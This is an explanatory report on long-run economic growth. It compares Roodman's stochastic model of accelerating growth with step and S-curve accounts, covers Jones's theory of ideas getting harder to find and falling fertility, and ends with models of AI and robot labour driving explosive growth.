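Suppose someone claims that world output has followed a certain curve, apart from errors:

output = curve + error

Any curve passes this test, because the error is whatever difference remains between the curve and the data. Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, points out that the curve could be the outline of the Manhattan skyline. The claim has content only if it comes with an assumption about how the errors behave, usually that they average zero and that one error doesn't help to predict the next. If an S-shaped curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps rising, every later error is positive. A run like that is evidence that the curve has the wrong shape, even if no single error is large.

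Shocks to long-run growth also have lasting effects. Suppose an economy growing at 0.1% a year, about the world's pace in the Middle Ages, loses a tenth of its output to a plague. If growth depends only on size, the economy takes about a century to recover and then follows its original path a century late. Its output in 2019 would be roughly what the world's actually was in 1913, or one twenty-seventh of the actual 2019 level. A method that treats the error at each date as independent can't represent how a modest medieval shock can lead to such a large gap today.

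### Roodman's model

Roodman builds the shocks into the growth process itself:

growth rate = s × size^B − decay + random shock

The first term is the familiar feedback from size to growth. Decay is a constant rate of loss, as tools wear out and people forget skills. The shocks arrive continuously, and each one changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth.

Roodman uses stochastic calculus to add up infinitely many tiny random steps. This gives a probability distribution for output at any later date, given output now, whether the gap is nine years or 5,000. He then chooses the values of s, B, decay and the size of the shocks that make the recorded series most probable.

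He tested the method by generating artificial histories with a known B and trying to recover that value. His estimates had a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the method Kremer used. He acknowledges that his method was bound to do well on this test because his own model had produced the histories.

The equation also has a basis in standard growth theory. Roodman gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If investment adds another unit of each, output quadruples, because twice as many workers and machines now use technology that is twice as good. With four times as much to invest, the economy next adds four units of each input. It then has six of each, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled each time, which is ordinary exponential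 growth.

### The estimates

Using output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is far above zero, and a formal test rejects constant growth over the whole period. In half of the simulations starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of about 16 years either way.

Shocks make the timing of takeoff much less certain in a simulation that begins in 10,000 BCE. In one chart of twenty such histories, one takes off by 3000 BCE while others still haven't by the year 5000. The median takeoff date is 1527. Recorded output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so the model can produce something like actual history without an unusual run of shocks.

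The results also depend on which observations Roodman includes. The table expresses the size at which growth just offsets decay as a number of people living on $400 a year.

| Data used | B | Median date of infinity | People needed to offset decay | People at the start | Chance at the start of never taking off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 193,000 | 125,000 | 98% |
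| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 112,000 | 125,000 | 61% |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 2.9 million | 4 million | 15% |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 173,000 | 4 million | Almost zero |

The 98% in the first row arises because, in that version, the human economy of a million years ago was too small for growth to outweigh decay. It needed a run of good luck to survive and take off, which happened in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman offers two explanations. We may be the lucky case, since only people in a history where humanity survived could study its growth. Or the model is badly incomplete for that period, since it has no Malthusian mechanism and uses the same values before and after people developed language.

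The second explanation is more convincing, because the result depends heavily on recent data. Dropping most of the yearly data after 1950 reduces the 98% to 61%, with a standard error of 51 percentage points. Observations from the last seventy years shouldn't have that much effect on an estimate of early humans' prospects.

Roodman mildly prefers the last row. It leaves out the period before language and uses one observation per decade, which reduces the influence of booms and recessions that could bias B downwards. These are reasonable choices, but keeping the yearly data moves the median from 2047 to 2073, outside the 95% range around 2047. That range therefore understates how uncertain the date is, even for someone who accepts the model.

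Fitting the same model to population gives almost the same B, 0.56, but a median date of 2175. For world income per person, B is 1.70 and the date is 2028. The income fit is poor, because the typical simulation that starts in 10,000 BCE takes off by about 6800 BCE. Roodman considers the model less suitable for these series, since people don't produce more people without food and tools, and an economy doesn't invest "income per person". Still, the spread of dates is a problem, because in his fuller theory, where output feeds every input, all the inputs reach infinity or collapse at the same moment. Separate dates for output and population suggest that the two are no longer growing together as that theory requires.

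### Where the record departs from the model

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) charts output against doubling time, and the Industrial Revolution appears almost perfectly on trend, though the paper calls its analysis very crude. Both revolutions similarly appear as gentle ripples in Roodman's charts. But his charts use logarithmic scales, which make large departures look small, so he also tested whether the ripples could be due to chance.

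For each date since 1600, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated growth up to that date, and ranked actual output among the simulated results. If the model were right, the ranks would be scattered evenly. Output in 1820 ranked at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 also ranked above the 90th, even though the simulations for those dates already took account of the fast growth before them. The four observations since 1990 all ranked low.

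The same pattern appears when Roodman fits the model to the whole series. Since 1960, each observation has ranked lower in its predicted range than the one before. The ranks are spread evenly enough to pass a statistical test, though he suspects this is only because there are so few of them. The ranks fail the test for independence (p = 0.007) because similar ranks tend to follow one another.

The next table shows what went wrong by comparing actual growth in each decade with the typical growth that Roodman's preferred values imply, given the world's actual output at the start of that decade.

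| Period | Growth implied by the model | Actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950–60 | 1.6% a year | 4.6% a year |
| 1960–70 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 1970–80 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| 2000–10 | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| 2010–19 | 6.5% | 3.5% |

The model underestimates growth in the 1950s and 1960s and overestimates it since 1980. Its growth rate rises with output, so it quadruples over the period, while actual growth slowed and then stayed between 3% and 4%.

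Roodman wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it on a public preprint server in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019. The paper's preferred values imply that output would grow by about 7.5% a year from 2019 to 2025, which would have made the world economy more than 50% larger. Instead, output fell by about 3% in 2020, during the pandemic, recovered in 2021 and then grew by a little over 3% a year. By 2025 it was about a fifth larger than in 2019.

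A shortfall of that size isn't very surprising under the model. More than one in ten simulated futures would do as badly over six years. But this is partly because the simulated shocks are so large. Roodman ties their size to output and B in a fixed way to keep the mathematics solvable, and he warns that this may misrepresent how random history was. With the preferred values, a typical one-year shock is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and 10% in 2019. Actual annual growth stayed between −1% and 8% from 1950 to 2019. With such large shocks, the model is compatible with almost any few years of modern growth, so its compatibility with the recent slowdown is weak support for it.

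### Separate accelerations

Roodman's rejection of constant growth doesn't rule out growth that rose in steps. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards. Fitting the growth equation to that world's whole history gives a B significantly above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once. Distinguishing a long acceleration from a single jump requires looking for acceleration before the jump.

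Garfinkel fitted the equation to population from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one date at a time. B wasn't significantly above zero until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly above zero for most of the period. But this depended mainly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, around the beginning of farming. Without that interval, there was again no significant evidence of acceleration until about the Industrial Revolution. Because the data are poor, he puts little weight on either result.

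Garfinkel had tested and rejected Kremer's version, in which the growth rate is proportional to size (B = 1). Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above zero, since any positive value gives accelerating growth, and his own estimate of B is about half of Kremer's. Evidence against B = 1 therefore might not weaken the case for smooth acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question, and that his essay had mixed the two questions in a way that could mislead.

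The two men also used the equation for different purposes. Garfinkel mainly wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution. The modern rise in growth can't count as evidence in that test, because every rival theory is also meant to explain it. Roodman mainly wanted to extrapolate, so he had no reason to discard the most recent and reliable data.

Garfinkel therefore prefers a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution more because of history than curve fitting. Britain produced a very large share of the important inventions, although China had about 30 times as many people and similarly advanced technology. This is odd if the number of potential inventors determined the pace of innovation. Institutions can also greatly affect growth without any difference in scale. South Korea's growth rate may have been around ten times North Korea's for much of its history. Perhaps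 every country before 1800 faced similarly strong barriers, and some then removed them.

The economic historian Robert Allen, as summarised by Garfinkel, explains how such a change could happen. In his account, expanding trade raised wages in England, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines, and England had cheap coal to run them. Trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and calculate. Together these conditions led to steam power and organised research, after which invention could sustain growth by itself and spread to other countries. Population is one of many influences in this account, and the nature of growth changes once several conditions are present at the same time.

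Kremer's defenders can reply that a theory of world growth needn't predict which country industrialises first. Shocks in Roodman's model can easily shift a takeoff by centuries. Christiano suspects that China would have had its own industrial revolution within a few centuries of Europe's. Garfinkel finds almost no historian who agrees. In the estimates he cites, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 while income per person fell by about a quarter. China's population surged, but largely because farmers could grow potatoes and maize from the Americas on poor land. On a timescale of a few centuries, these trends are evidence against China being close to industrialising. But they are consistent with a model in which 500 years of bad luck is normal, so the model is hard to test on any single country.

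Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth sped up in separate accelerations rather than smoothly, and he puts significant weight on all of them being in the past. But he wants a simple theory that would produce them, an equation in which the present state of the economy determines when the next acceleration comes. Hanson's modes depend on dates and growth rates that the model takes as given. Garfinkel points to formal models in which, for example, an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is good enough. These provide part of what Roodman wants, since technology triggers the change rather than a preset date. But they are built to explain a transition that economists already know about, and they don't imply another.

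### What extra parameters cost

Christiano objects that a description with steps has an unfair advantage in any comparison of fit. Each step needs a date and a new growth rate, and someone who can adjust all of these after seeing the data will probably find a good match. He proposes giving each particular version of a more flexible model lower odds before comparing it with the data.

For example, two models might seem equally likely before we look at the data. One has a single adjustable number with ten possible values, and the other has three such numbers. If each model's probability is split equally among its versions, each version of the simple model gets a tenth of it and each version of the flexible model gets a thousandth. The best flexible version must then make the data 100 times as probable as the best simple version does for the two to end up equally likely.

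Roodman's model has four adjustable parameters, including one for the size of the shocks, while Hanson's three joined modes have eight, none of them for shocks. Christiano also thinks that three plain exponentials fit the data after 1500 very badly, and that growth clearly accelerated over those centuries. He thinks people take the steps seriously mainly because they have always heard about an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

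This is a good argument against treating the close fit of Hanson's modes as a reason to accept them. It is weaker against Garfinkel, who doesn't claim that growth before or after the Industrial Revolution was exactly exponential. A drawn-out transition that reached countries at different times could also look smooth in world totals after 1500. Historians also have evidence for their revolutions besides output estimates, such as changes in energy use and in how people organised research. Garfinkel thinks this evidence deserves at least as much weight as simplicity. That seems fair, given how poorly the simple model predicts both the nineteenth century and the decades since 1980.

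Garfinkel lists many ways that industrial economies differ from farming ones, including energy, transport, education, law and attitudes to progress. Christiano has a better reply to this point. He argues that if all of these affect growth and they changed at different times, growth should have risen gradually, so a sudden rise requires them to have changed together. Garfinkel believes that they did, over a few centuries, and that some caused others, but he concedes that historians' explanations for this are never fully satisfying.

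Part of the disagreement is about how to count time. Christiano expects accelerations to come every so many doublings of output, while Garfinkel, in his regressions, treats them as possible in any year. World output doubled about 7.4 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and about 8.1 times between 1500 and 2019. Counting by doublings therefore puts more than half of the evidence in the last five centuries, where the figures are better and growth plainly sped up, while counting by years puts only 4% of it there.

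Counting doublings also makes the recent slowdown stronger evidence against the smooth model. Output has doubled about three times since 1960. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have more than tripled over that period, but it fell from nearly 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3.5% in the 2010s. Christiano accepts that decades of stagnation should raise the odds of further stagnation.

### A series of S-curves

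Economic growth may also consist of many separate improvements, each of which starts slowly, spreads quickly and then runs out. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, described growth this way in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. The first few hundred farms to replace ploughs with tractors may gain enormously, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm that could use a tractor has one. Tariff cuts also reach a limit, since a government can't cut a tariff below zero. Total output appears to grow exponentially when such improvements come close together and to stagnate when they are far apart.

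Howes adds, in line with the share law, that a brilliant advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Remarkable advances in farming have little effect on total output today because farming is now a small part of the economy. Inventions could therefore have arrived steadily for centuries while total growth rose and fell with the importance of the sectors they improved.

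Other participants disagreed about whether real industries follow S-curves. One said that most grow quickly, then level off and often decline. Christiano answered that the adoption of a technology has to level off, because there are only so many users, but that productivity in industries such as semiconductors and batteries has risen fairly continuously for decades. One commenter saw mostly steady trends in a published chart of falling technology costs, while another saw curves levelling off in the same chart. Anyone free to choose the number, size and timing of the S-curves can reproduce almost any rising series, so a good fit would again be weak evidence.

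Explaining the record requires knowing what determines how often improvements arrive. If each one eventually adds 10% to output, growth of 0.1% a year requires one about every 95 years, and growth of 3% requires one about every three years. If a larger economy produces improvements more often, total output accelerates smoothly, as in the feedback loop. If a few improvements are far larger than the rest, history looks like a series of steps. And if the supply of improvements is finite, all modern growth could be one large S-curve, as another commenter suggested, with most of the important inventions already made and growth eventually returning to zero.

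Among the alternatives to smooth acceleration, Garfinkel prefers an even looser one. He imagines that growth in each era was irregular and stayed below a rough ceiling, which farming and then industry raised. This fits the bursts and declines in the archaeological record better than clean exponentials do, but forecasters can extrapolate very little from it.

### What each reading implies about another acceleration

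Neither reading makes another acceleration unlikely. Garfinkel, who leans towards steps, argues that because growth has jumped twice in human history, the odds of at least one more jump should be above 50%, though this depends on the odds one starts with. Christiano, who leans towards smooth acceleration, sums up the historical evidence on whether a takeoff will come soon as "maybe, maybe not".

Roodman notes that anyone who gives his model even a tiny probability should have an infinite expectation for future output. This is a poor reason to expect extreme growth, because it depends entirely on the part of the model that he agrees can't be literally true. A large finite economy would still matter, but one would have to estimate its size and probability separately.

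The readings differ more in what has to happen before growth speeds up. On the step view, growth stays near its present rate until something new raises it, as farming and fossil-fuelled industry did. The past pattern is a reason to look for such a cause but doesn't identify one, so a forecast of faster growth is only as good as the case for a particular candidate. AI Impacts similarly says that, on the step view, growth would be slower than the smooth curve predicts while the present mode lasts, and might then suddenly become much faster.

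In the smooth model, growth can keep accelerating without a new cause, as long as larger output still leads to more people, machines and ideas, and these still raise output. As in Kremer's model, this can hold even if ideas become harder to find. Roodman adapts estimates of falling research productivity in the United States since 1930 to his own framework and gets values that correspond to a B of about 0.15, which is low but still enough for acceleration. This result assumes that every other input continues to grow with output. Population no longer does, so a defender of the smooth model has to explain what could replace it in the feedback loop.

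## Why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century

In rich countries, the feedback between population and ideas began to break down in the late nineteenth century, when people who could afford more children began to have fewer. Income per person kept rising, but at a fairly steady pace. In the United States it has grown by 1.7% a year on average since 1820, according to Roodman. World output grows faster because population is rising and poorer countries are catching up, but its growth has slowed since the 1960s, whereas the smooth model implies that it should have sped up. A conventional forecast is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth and catching up fade.

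Demographers call the change in family size the demographic transition. Death rates fall, birth rates follow some decades later, and population grows quickly in between. World fertility fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s, and a population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. In 2019 the United Nations put fertility at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) takes these figures as a sign that world population may eventually shrink instead of levelling off.

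Davidson dates the break in the feedback loop to about 1880. That date fits the steady growth of income in the richest countries since about 1900, but it fits the world total less well, because world population growth kept rising until 1968. A possible explanation is that most of the later increase came in countries that then did little of the world's research.

### Fewer children, more schooling

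In Western Europe, the link between output and population weakened gradually. According to *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997), population grew about two-thirds as fast as output between 1500 and 1820, 40% as fast between 1820 and 1870, and 20% as fast between 1929 and 1990.

Galor and Weil explain the fall in births by the speed of technological change, whereas many economists explain it by the level of income. In their model, parents divide their time between paid work and raising children, and children who get more schooling take more time to raise. Parents care about their children's total earning power, so they choose between having many children with little schooling and having a few with more.

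When technology hardly changes, a farmer's children can learn nearly everything they need by watching their parents, and school adds little. When it changes quickly, what the parents know goes out of date, and people who can work out how to use new methods earn more. Educating the children they already have then becomes a better use of parents' time than raising another.

Faster progress also raises incomes, which lets parents afford more children. At first this effect is stronger, so population growth speeds up. Later the return to schooling outweighs it, and population growth falls. Better-educated children also improve technology faster when they grow up, which makes schooling even more valuable. Because a larger population speeds up technological progress, the feedback loop itself eventually breaks the link between higher output and population growth.

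The English figures fit this account. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 153.6 a year in the 1870s to 109.0 in 1901–10. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born around 1900. But incomes, women's wages and children's chances of survival were rising too, so we can't tell from the timing alone which mattered most. Economists have proposed several triggers, and *Fertility and Growth* (Galor 2012) compares them against the evidence.

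Forecasts of family size depend on why families became small. If high income is the cause, families should stay small for as long as people are rich. If the cause is rapid technological change, a long slowdown would reduce the return to schooling, and families might grow again.

### Growth that needs ever more researchers

Smaller families didn't immediately mean fewer researchers, because more people went to school and a larger share of them went into research. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out a theory of how far that can go. In a simplified form that ignores duplicated work, technology improves according to

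growth rate of A = c × R / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the scale exponent B, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a fixed rate forever. If β is 3, each doubling of technology multiplies the research needed for another 1% improvement by eight.

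Growth can stay constant only if R / A^β stays constant. Since A^β grows β times as fast as A, research effort has to grow that fast as well, which gives

growth rate of A = (growth rate of R) / β

With β at 3, research effort that rises by 4% a year produces productivity growth of about 1.3% a year.

The number of researchers can outgrow the population for a while, but not once everyone is a researcher. In the long run, therefore,

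growth of income per person = (population growth) / β

Population growth of 1% a year would then support income growth of only a third of a percent. Unlike Kremer, Jones assumes that technology doesn't affect population growth, so income growth levels off instead of accelerating.

In this theory, research subsidies raise income permanently but raise its growth rate only temporarily. How long the effect on growth lasts depends heavily on β. If growth starts at 2% and its long-run rate is 1%, half of the gap closes in about 14 years when β is 3, and in about two centuries when β is 0.2.

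### How hard ideas have become to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by comparing productivity growth with research effort. For the United States as a whole, they measured research effort as the number of researchers that spending on research, software and other intellectual products could have hired, dividing that spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

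That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth fell by a little under half over the same period, whereas it should have risen 23-fold if β were 0. Each researcher contributed about 1/41 as much to the growth rate as in the 1930s, and the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. The estimate of β is 3.4, which Jones rounds to about 3 in a later review.

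Research productivity has also declined in narrower fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yet β for chips is only 0.2, because that increase was spread over many doublings, each only slightly harder than the last. For corn yields, β is 4.5 or 7.2, depending on how broadly one counts research. In cotton, however, research became more productive on one of the two measures.

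Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement, but a commentary from Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. One could just as well count improvements of a fixed size. A field that goes from 100 units to 101 and later from 1,000 to 1,001 has then made two equal steps, although the second is a much smaller percentage. The choice matters for chips, where fixed-size steps became easier. But fixed-size steps become harder whenever β is above 1, as it is for the whole economy, so the finding holds there under either definition.

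The measure of research effort is a bigger worry. Firms may spend more on research to defend their position against rivals, without looking for anything very new, and the American figures leave out foreign researchers whose ideas Americans use. Jones suspects that official figures also miss much informal research, such as the work of starting a company. If true effort had grown by 2% a year instead of 4.3%, the method would give a β of a little under 2. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods, warns that such estimates can be highly uncertain or unreliable. It seems fairly safe to conclude that β is above zero, but the estimate of 3 is much less certain.

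A β of 3 also casts doubt on the idea that smaller families alone stopped the acceleration. In Kremer's model, with land's exponent at one-third and invention proportional to population, B falls to zero at β = 3, so growth would not have accelerated even if people had kept turning every gain into more children. Since growth did speed up at some point, ideas may have been easier to build on in farming societies, or land may have mattered less than Kremer's generous value implies. Either way, growth may have stopped accelerating partly because ideas became harder to find, whatever happened to family size.

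### What kept growth near 2%

Even in Jones's theory, population growth explains little of recent American growth. Income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1950, which he breaks down as follows.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
| --- | --- |
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |
| People and resources in more suitable uses | 0.3 |
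| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Every source of growth except population growth has a limit. Americans' average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but graduation rates have levelled off since the 1990s. The share of people with jobs rose from about 55% to 62%, largely because more women took paid work. Falling discrimination let more women and Black Americans enter occupations that suited their talents, but that gain can't be repeated once the barriers are gone.

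Jones says that some of these figures are rough. He assumes a β of about 3 and finds the contribution of the research share by subtraction. If β were 1, population growth would account for one percentage point and the rising research share for nothing. The gain from better use of people and resources is also uncertain, because another study finds that American manufacturers have become worse at allocating resources.

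Even so, the ceilings needn't slow growth for decades. In Jones's accounting, the share of workers doing research grows by about 2% a year. If one worker in a hundred does research today, the share could grow at that pace for 115 years before it reached one in ten. This calculation doesn't account for whether so many people would be good at research.

### If the population falls

In Jones's theory, if fertility stays below replacement, the number of researchers falls while ideas become harder to find. Income per person therefore approaches a ceiling while the population shrinks towards zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

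The following table gives the results of his equation for a world where income per person initially grows at 1% a year, β is 3 and the share of people who produce ideas never changes. All figures are multiples of today's level. The last column shows what would happen if the population stayed constant.

| Years from now | Population, falling 1% a year | Income per person, falling population | World output, falling population | Income per person, stable population |
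| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.61 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.43 | 0.52 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 1.53 | 0.21 | 1.91 |
| In the very long run | 0 | 1.59 | 0 | No limit |

After a century, a stable population reaches an income that the shrinking population never quite reaches, and it keeps getting richer, though more and more slowly. When the population shrinks, world output stops growing immediately and then declines.

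Jones estimates a ceiling on income 60% to 90% above today's level, depending on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Even if ideas don't get harder to find, growth ends because sustaining it would require a constant number of researchers, and the number is falling. In that case, the ceiling is about 170% above today's income.

As population fell, each person would have more machines and land, but this wouldn't offset the loss of ideas. Machines wear out at 3% to 5% a year or more, faster than population is likely to fall, so the amount per person wouldn't rise indefinitely. Land doesn't wear out, but having more of it would do little to make people rich, even if one person had the whole planet.

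The assumption of permanent decline is more doubtful than the mathematics. Jones mentions that groups with large families, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, become a larger share of the population, which could eventually raise average fertility. Governments might also find policies that raise it. In another version of his model, where people choose how many children to have, a society can wait so long to act that even the best policy leads to a shrinking population. This result is less general than the main one because it depends on how much weight the policy gives to the number of people as well as to their income.

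### Over, paused or a coincidence

Roodman thinks constant growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In a model where output feeds every input, growth nearly always speeds up or dies away. It stays constant only if the feedback is exactly proportional. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that one input grows at a constant rate, which the model doesn't explain. Most of the papers Davidson looked at that project world output to 2100 assumed that technology would advance at a constant exponential rate, so they can't be evidence that it will.

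Jones defends steady growth by giving population a special status. Population growth is a historical fact, so a theory can take it as given. Reproduction is also inherently proportional, because twice as many parents can have twice as many children. Some bacteria, for example, double every 20 minutes for as long as they have nutrients. Education doesn't work like this, since a child whose parents have twice as much skill doesn't learn twice as much in an hour at school. Once population growth is given, any β above zero produces steady income growth, so β doesn't have to be finely tuned.

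This answers part of Roodman's objection, but proportional reproduction gives a constant growth rate only while family size stays the same, and family size changed. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, with no matching fall in income growth. Jones would reply that ideas cross borders, so the population of one country isn't the relevant one. That is reasonable, but in his own accounting population growth contributes only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points, so steady population growth can't be the main reason American income grew steadily after 1950.

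Growth therefore seems to have stayed steady largely by coincidence, because schooling, women's employment and research rose at about the right times to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A coincidence lasting 150 years is somewhat suspicious, but Davidson points out that the trend is much less regular in England and in Western Europe as a whole, so part of what needs explaining may be specific to the United States.

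If so, the steady century is weak evidence that growth will stay near 2%. Economists in the survey that Davidson uses expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average until 2100, and all of them thought growth was 90% likely to stay below 5%. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, and the only growth rates they saw in the survey were for 1900 to 2000. Their forecast is sensible if the trends behind that century's growth continue, but several of those trends have limits and at least one has already levelled off.

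The acceleration is over for good only if research effort remains tied to a human population that no longer grows in response to output. On present trends it will, and growth is then more likely to slow than to continue at 2% for another century. But better technology still raises output, and people can still spend output on research. Jones thinks China, India and women everywhere could supply many talented researchers whom the world has so far missed. They could keep growth going for decades, though each such gain can happen only once. Growth would accelerate again only if the supply of researchers rose with output, as it did when more food meant more people. This is why economists who expect another acceleration look to machines that can do research.

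## Machines that do human work as the next growing force

Rich economies can spend their output on more machines and buildings, but since family size stopped rising with income, they no longer turn it into more workers. Machine labour, meaning AI systems and robots doing work that would otherwise require people, would remove that limit. It would make labour an accumulable input, one that people can expand by spending output on it. A firm that needed another hundred accountants or bricklayers could buy machines to do the work, then spend part of the income from that work on more machines.

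Machine labour could also avoid two of the limits that held back earlier fast-growing activities. Neolithic farmers ran short of new land, and light became so cheap that the British never spent more than about 2% of their incomes on it. Machines that can do any job can switch to whichever work pays best, including work in the factories that build more machines.

### Letting capital buy labour

A standard equation for output is

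output = A × capital^α × labour^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If α is 0.3, doubling capital while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 23%. Output per unit of capital falls by 38%. This leaves less to reinvest relative to the capital stock, so growth from investment alone fades. Davidson explains that once workers are fully occupied with the machines they have, another machine adds very little.

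Now suppose that capital can buy labour. Each machine worker costs c, and machine workers are so numerous that human labour hardly affects the total. Owners get the most output by putting a fraction α of their capital into ordinary equipment and the rest into machine workers:

output = A × (α × capital)^α × ((1−α) × capital / c)^(1−α)

The two exponents on capital now add up to 1, so output is proportional to capital and returns no longer diminish. If people reinvest a fixed fraction of output, the economy grows exponentially even if technology never improves again.

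Machine labour would also earn 1 − α of all income, or 70% in this example, so it would account for most activity in this report's sense.

### The price at which machines multiply

How fast such an economy grows depends on what the machines cost. Suppose that a machine costs c, does work worth w a year, and its owners reinvest a fraction s of what it earns in more machines. Then

growth of the stock = s × w/c − depreciation

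The table assumes that owners reinvest 20% of earnings and that 10% of the machines wear out each year.

| Cost of a machine (c) | Growth of the stock |
| --- | --- |
| Half of w | 30% a year |
| Equal to w | 10% |
| Twice w | 0% |
| Ten times w | −8% |

The machines in the first and last rows have the same abilities. If a machine costs half its yearly earnings, the stock doubles in under three years. If it costs ten times its yearly earnings, even owners who reinvested everything could only replace the machines that wear out. Inventing a machine that can do all human work therefore needn't change growth until the machine becomes cheap. If its price halved every two and a half years, it would fall from ten times w to half of w in about 11 years.

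The fraction that people reinvest could also change. In a 1998 essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson distinguishes slow growth, where people's preference for having things sooner limits the returns on investment, from fast growth, where the world's wealth available to invest is the limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated the price threshold from American data. They held technology constant and asked when output would grow by more than 30% a year. Their answer was

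cost of a machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

If people save 20% of output, the threshold is about $15,000. The actual cost was estimated by dividing a best guess of how much computation a human brain does, 10^15 operations a second, by how much computation a dollar bought in 2023. The result was also about $15,000, so explosive growth looked just about affordable.

That match depends heavily on what a machine worker is assumed to cost. The chip in their calculation costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy over three years and delivers 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second after allowing for idle time. A machine worker would need five-eighths of a chip, or about $19,000 for the chip and $37,500 with the energy. At the higher price, people would have to save about 38% of output for the match to hold. If the brain does ten times as much computation as the best guess, which Erdil and Besiroglu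 consider possible, a machine worker costs $150,000 and growth at a 20% savings rate is only about 6%. These costs also leave out robot bodies, and an industrial robot for spot welding cost around $100,000.

But Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of computation tenfold in a little over eight years. Software might also eventually need less computation than a brain does. Their calculation provides much better evidence that an affordable price exists than that the world had reached it by 2023.

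Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss an objection about who would use all this output. When the human population doubles, output can double while everyone lives as before. Machines don't count as consumers, so output could keep growing only if each person received much more, and that might require better goods rather than more of the same. They reply that bringing everyone in a typical country up to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. This is a fair answer for a while, but at 30% annual growth, output would grow a hundredfold in about 18 years.

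### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson announced an early version of his model in September 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary computers, which make human workers more productive, from machines intelligent enough to replace those workers. Both run on hardware whose price falls steadily.

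Output depends on labour with an exponent of 0.25, on computers with an exponent of 0.02 and on all other capital with an exponent of 0.5. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose such strong diminishing returns to keep the estimates conservative. Growth then settles at

growth = (T + 0.25 × P + 0.02 × F) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)

where T is the growth of general technology (1% a year), P is the growth of the human population (1.5%) and F is the rate at which computer prices fall (34.7%, which halves them every two years). The result is 4.3% a year.

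At first, machine workers cost more than people, so nobody buys them. Buyers wait longer if prices are falling, because a machine has to earn back both the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. For example, at 5% interest, a machine that never wore out would be worth buying at up to 20 times its yearly earnings if prices were stable, but only 2.5 times if prices halved every two years.

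Once machine workers are worth buying, they do almost all the work. The 0.25 that belonged to human labour now belongs to computers, so their exponent rises from 0.02 to 0.27:

growth = (T + 0.27 × F) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

This gives growth of 45% a year, which doubles the economy about every 18 months. If all the exponents are a fifth larger, and general technology improves more slowly so that today's growth rate stays the same, the economy doubles in less than six months.

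Most of that growth comes from the assumption that computer prices keep falling. The next table shows this by changing only how fast prices fall in Hanson's equation.

| Computer prices | Growth without machine workers | Growth with machine workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve every 2 years | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Halve every 4 years | 3.6% | 25% |
| Halve every 10 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| Stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |

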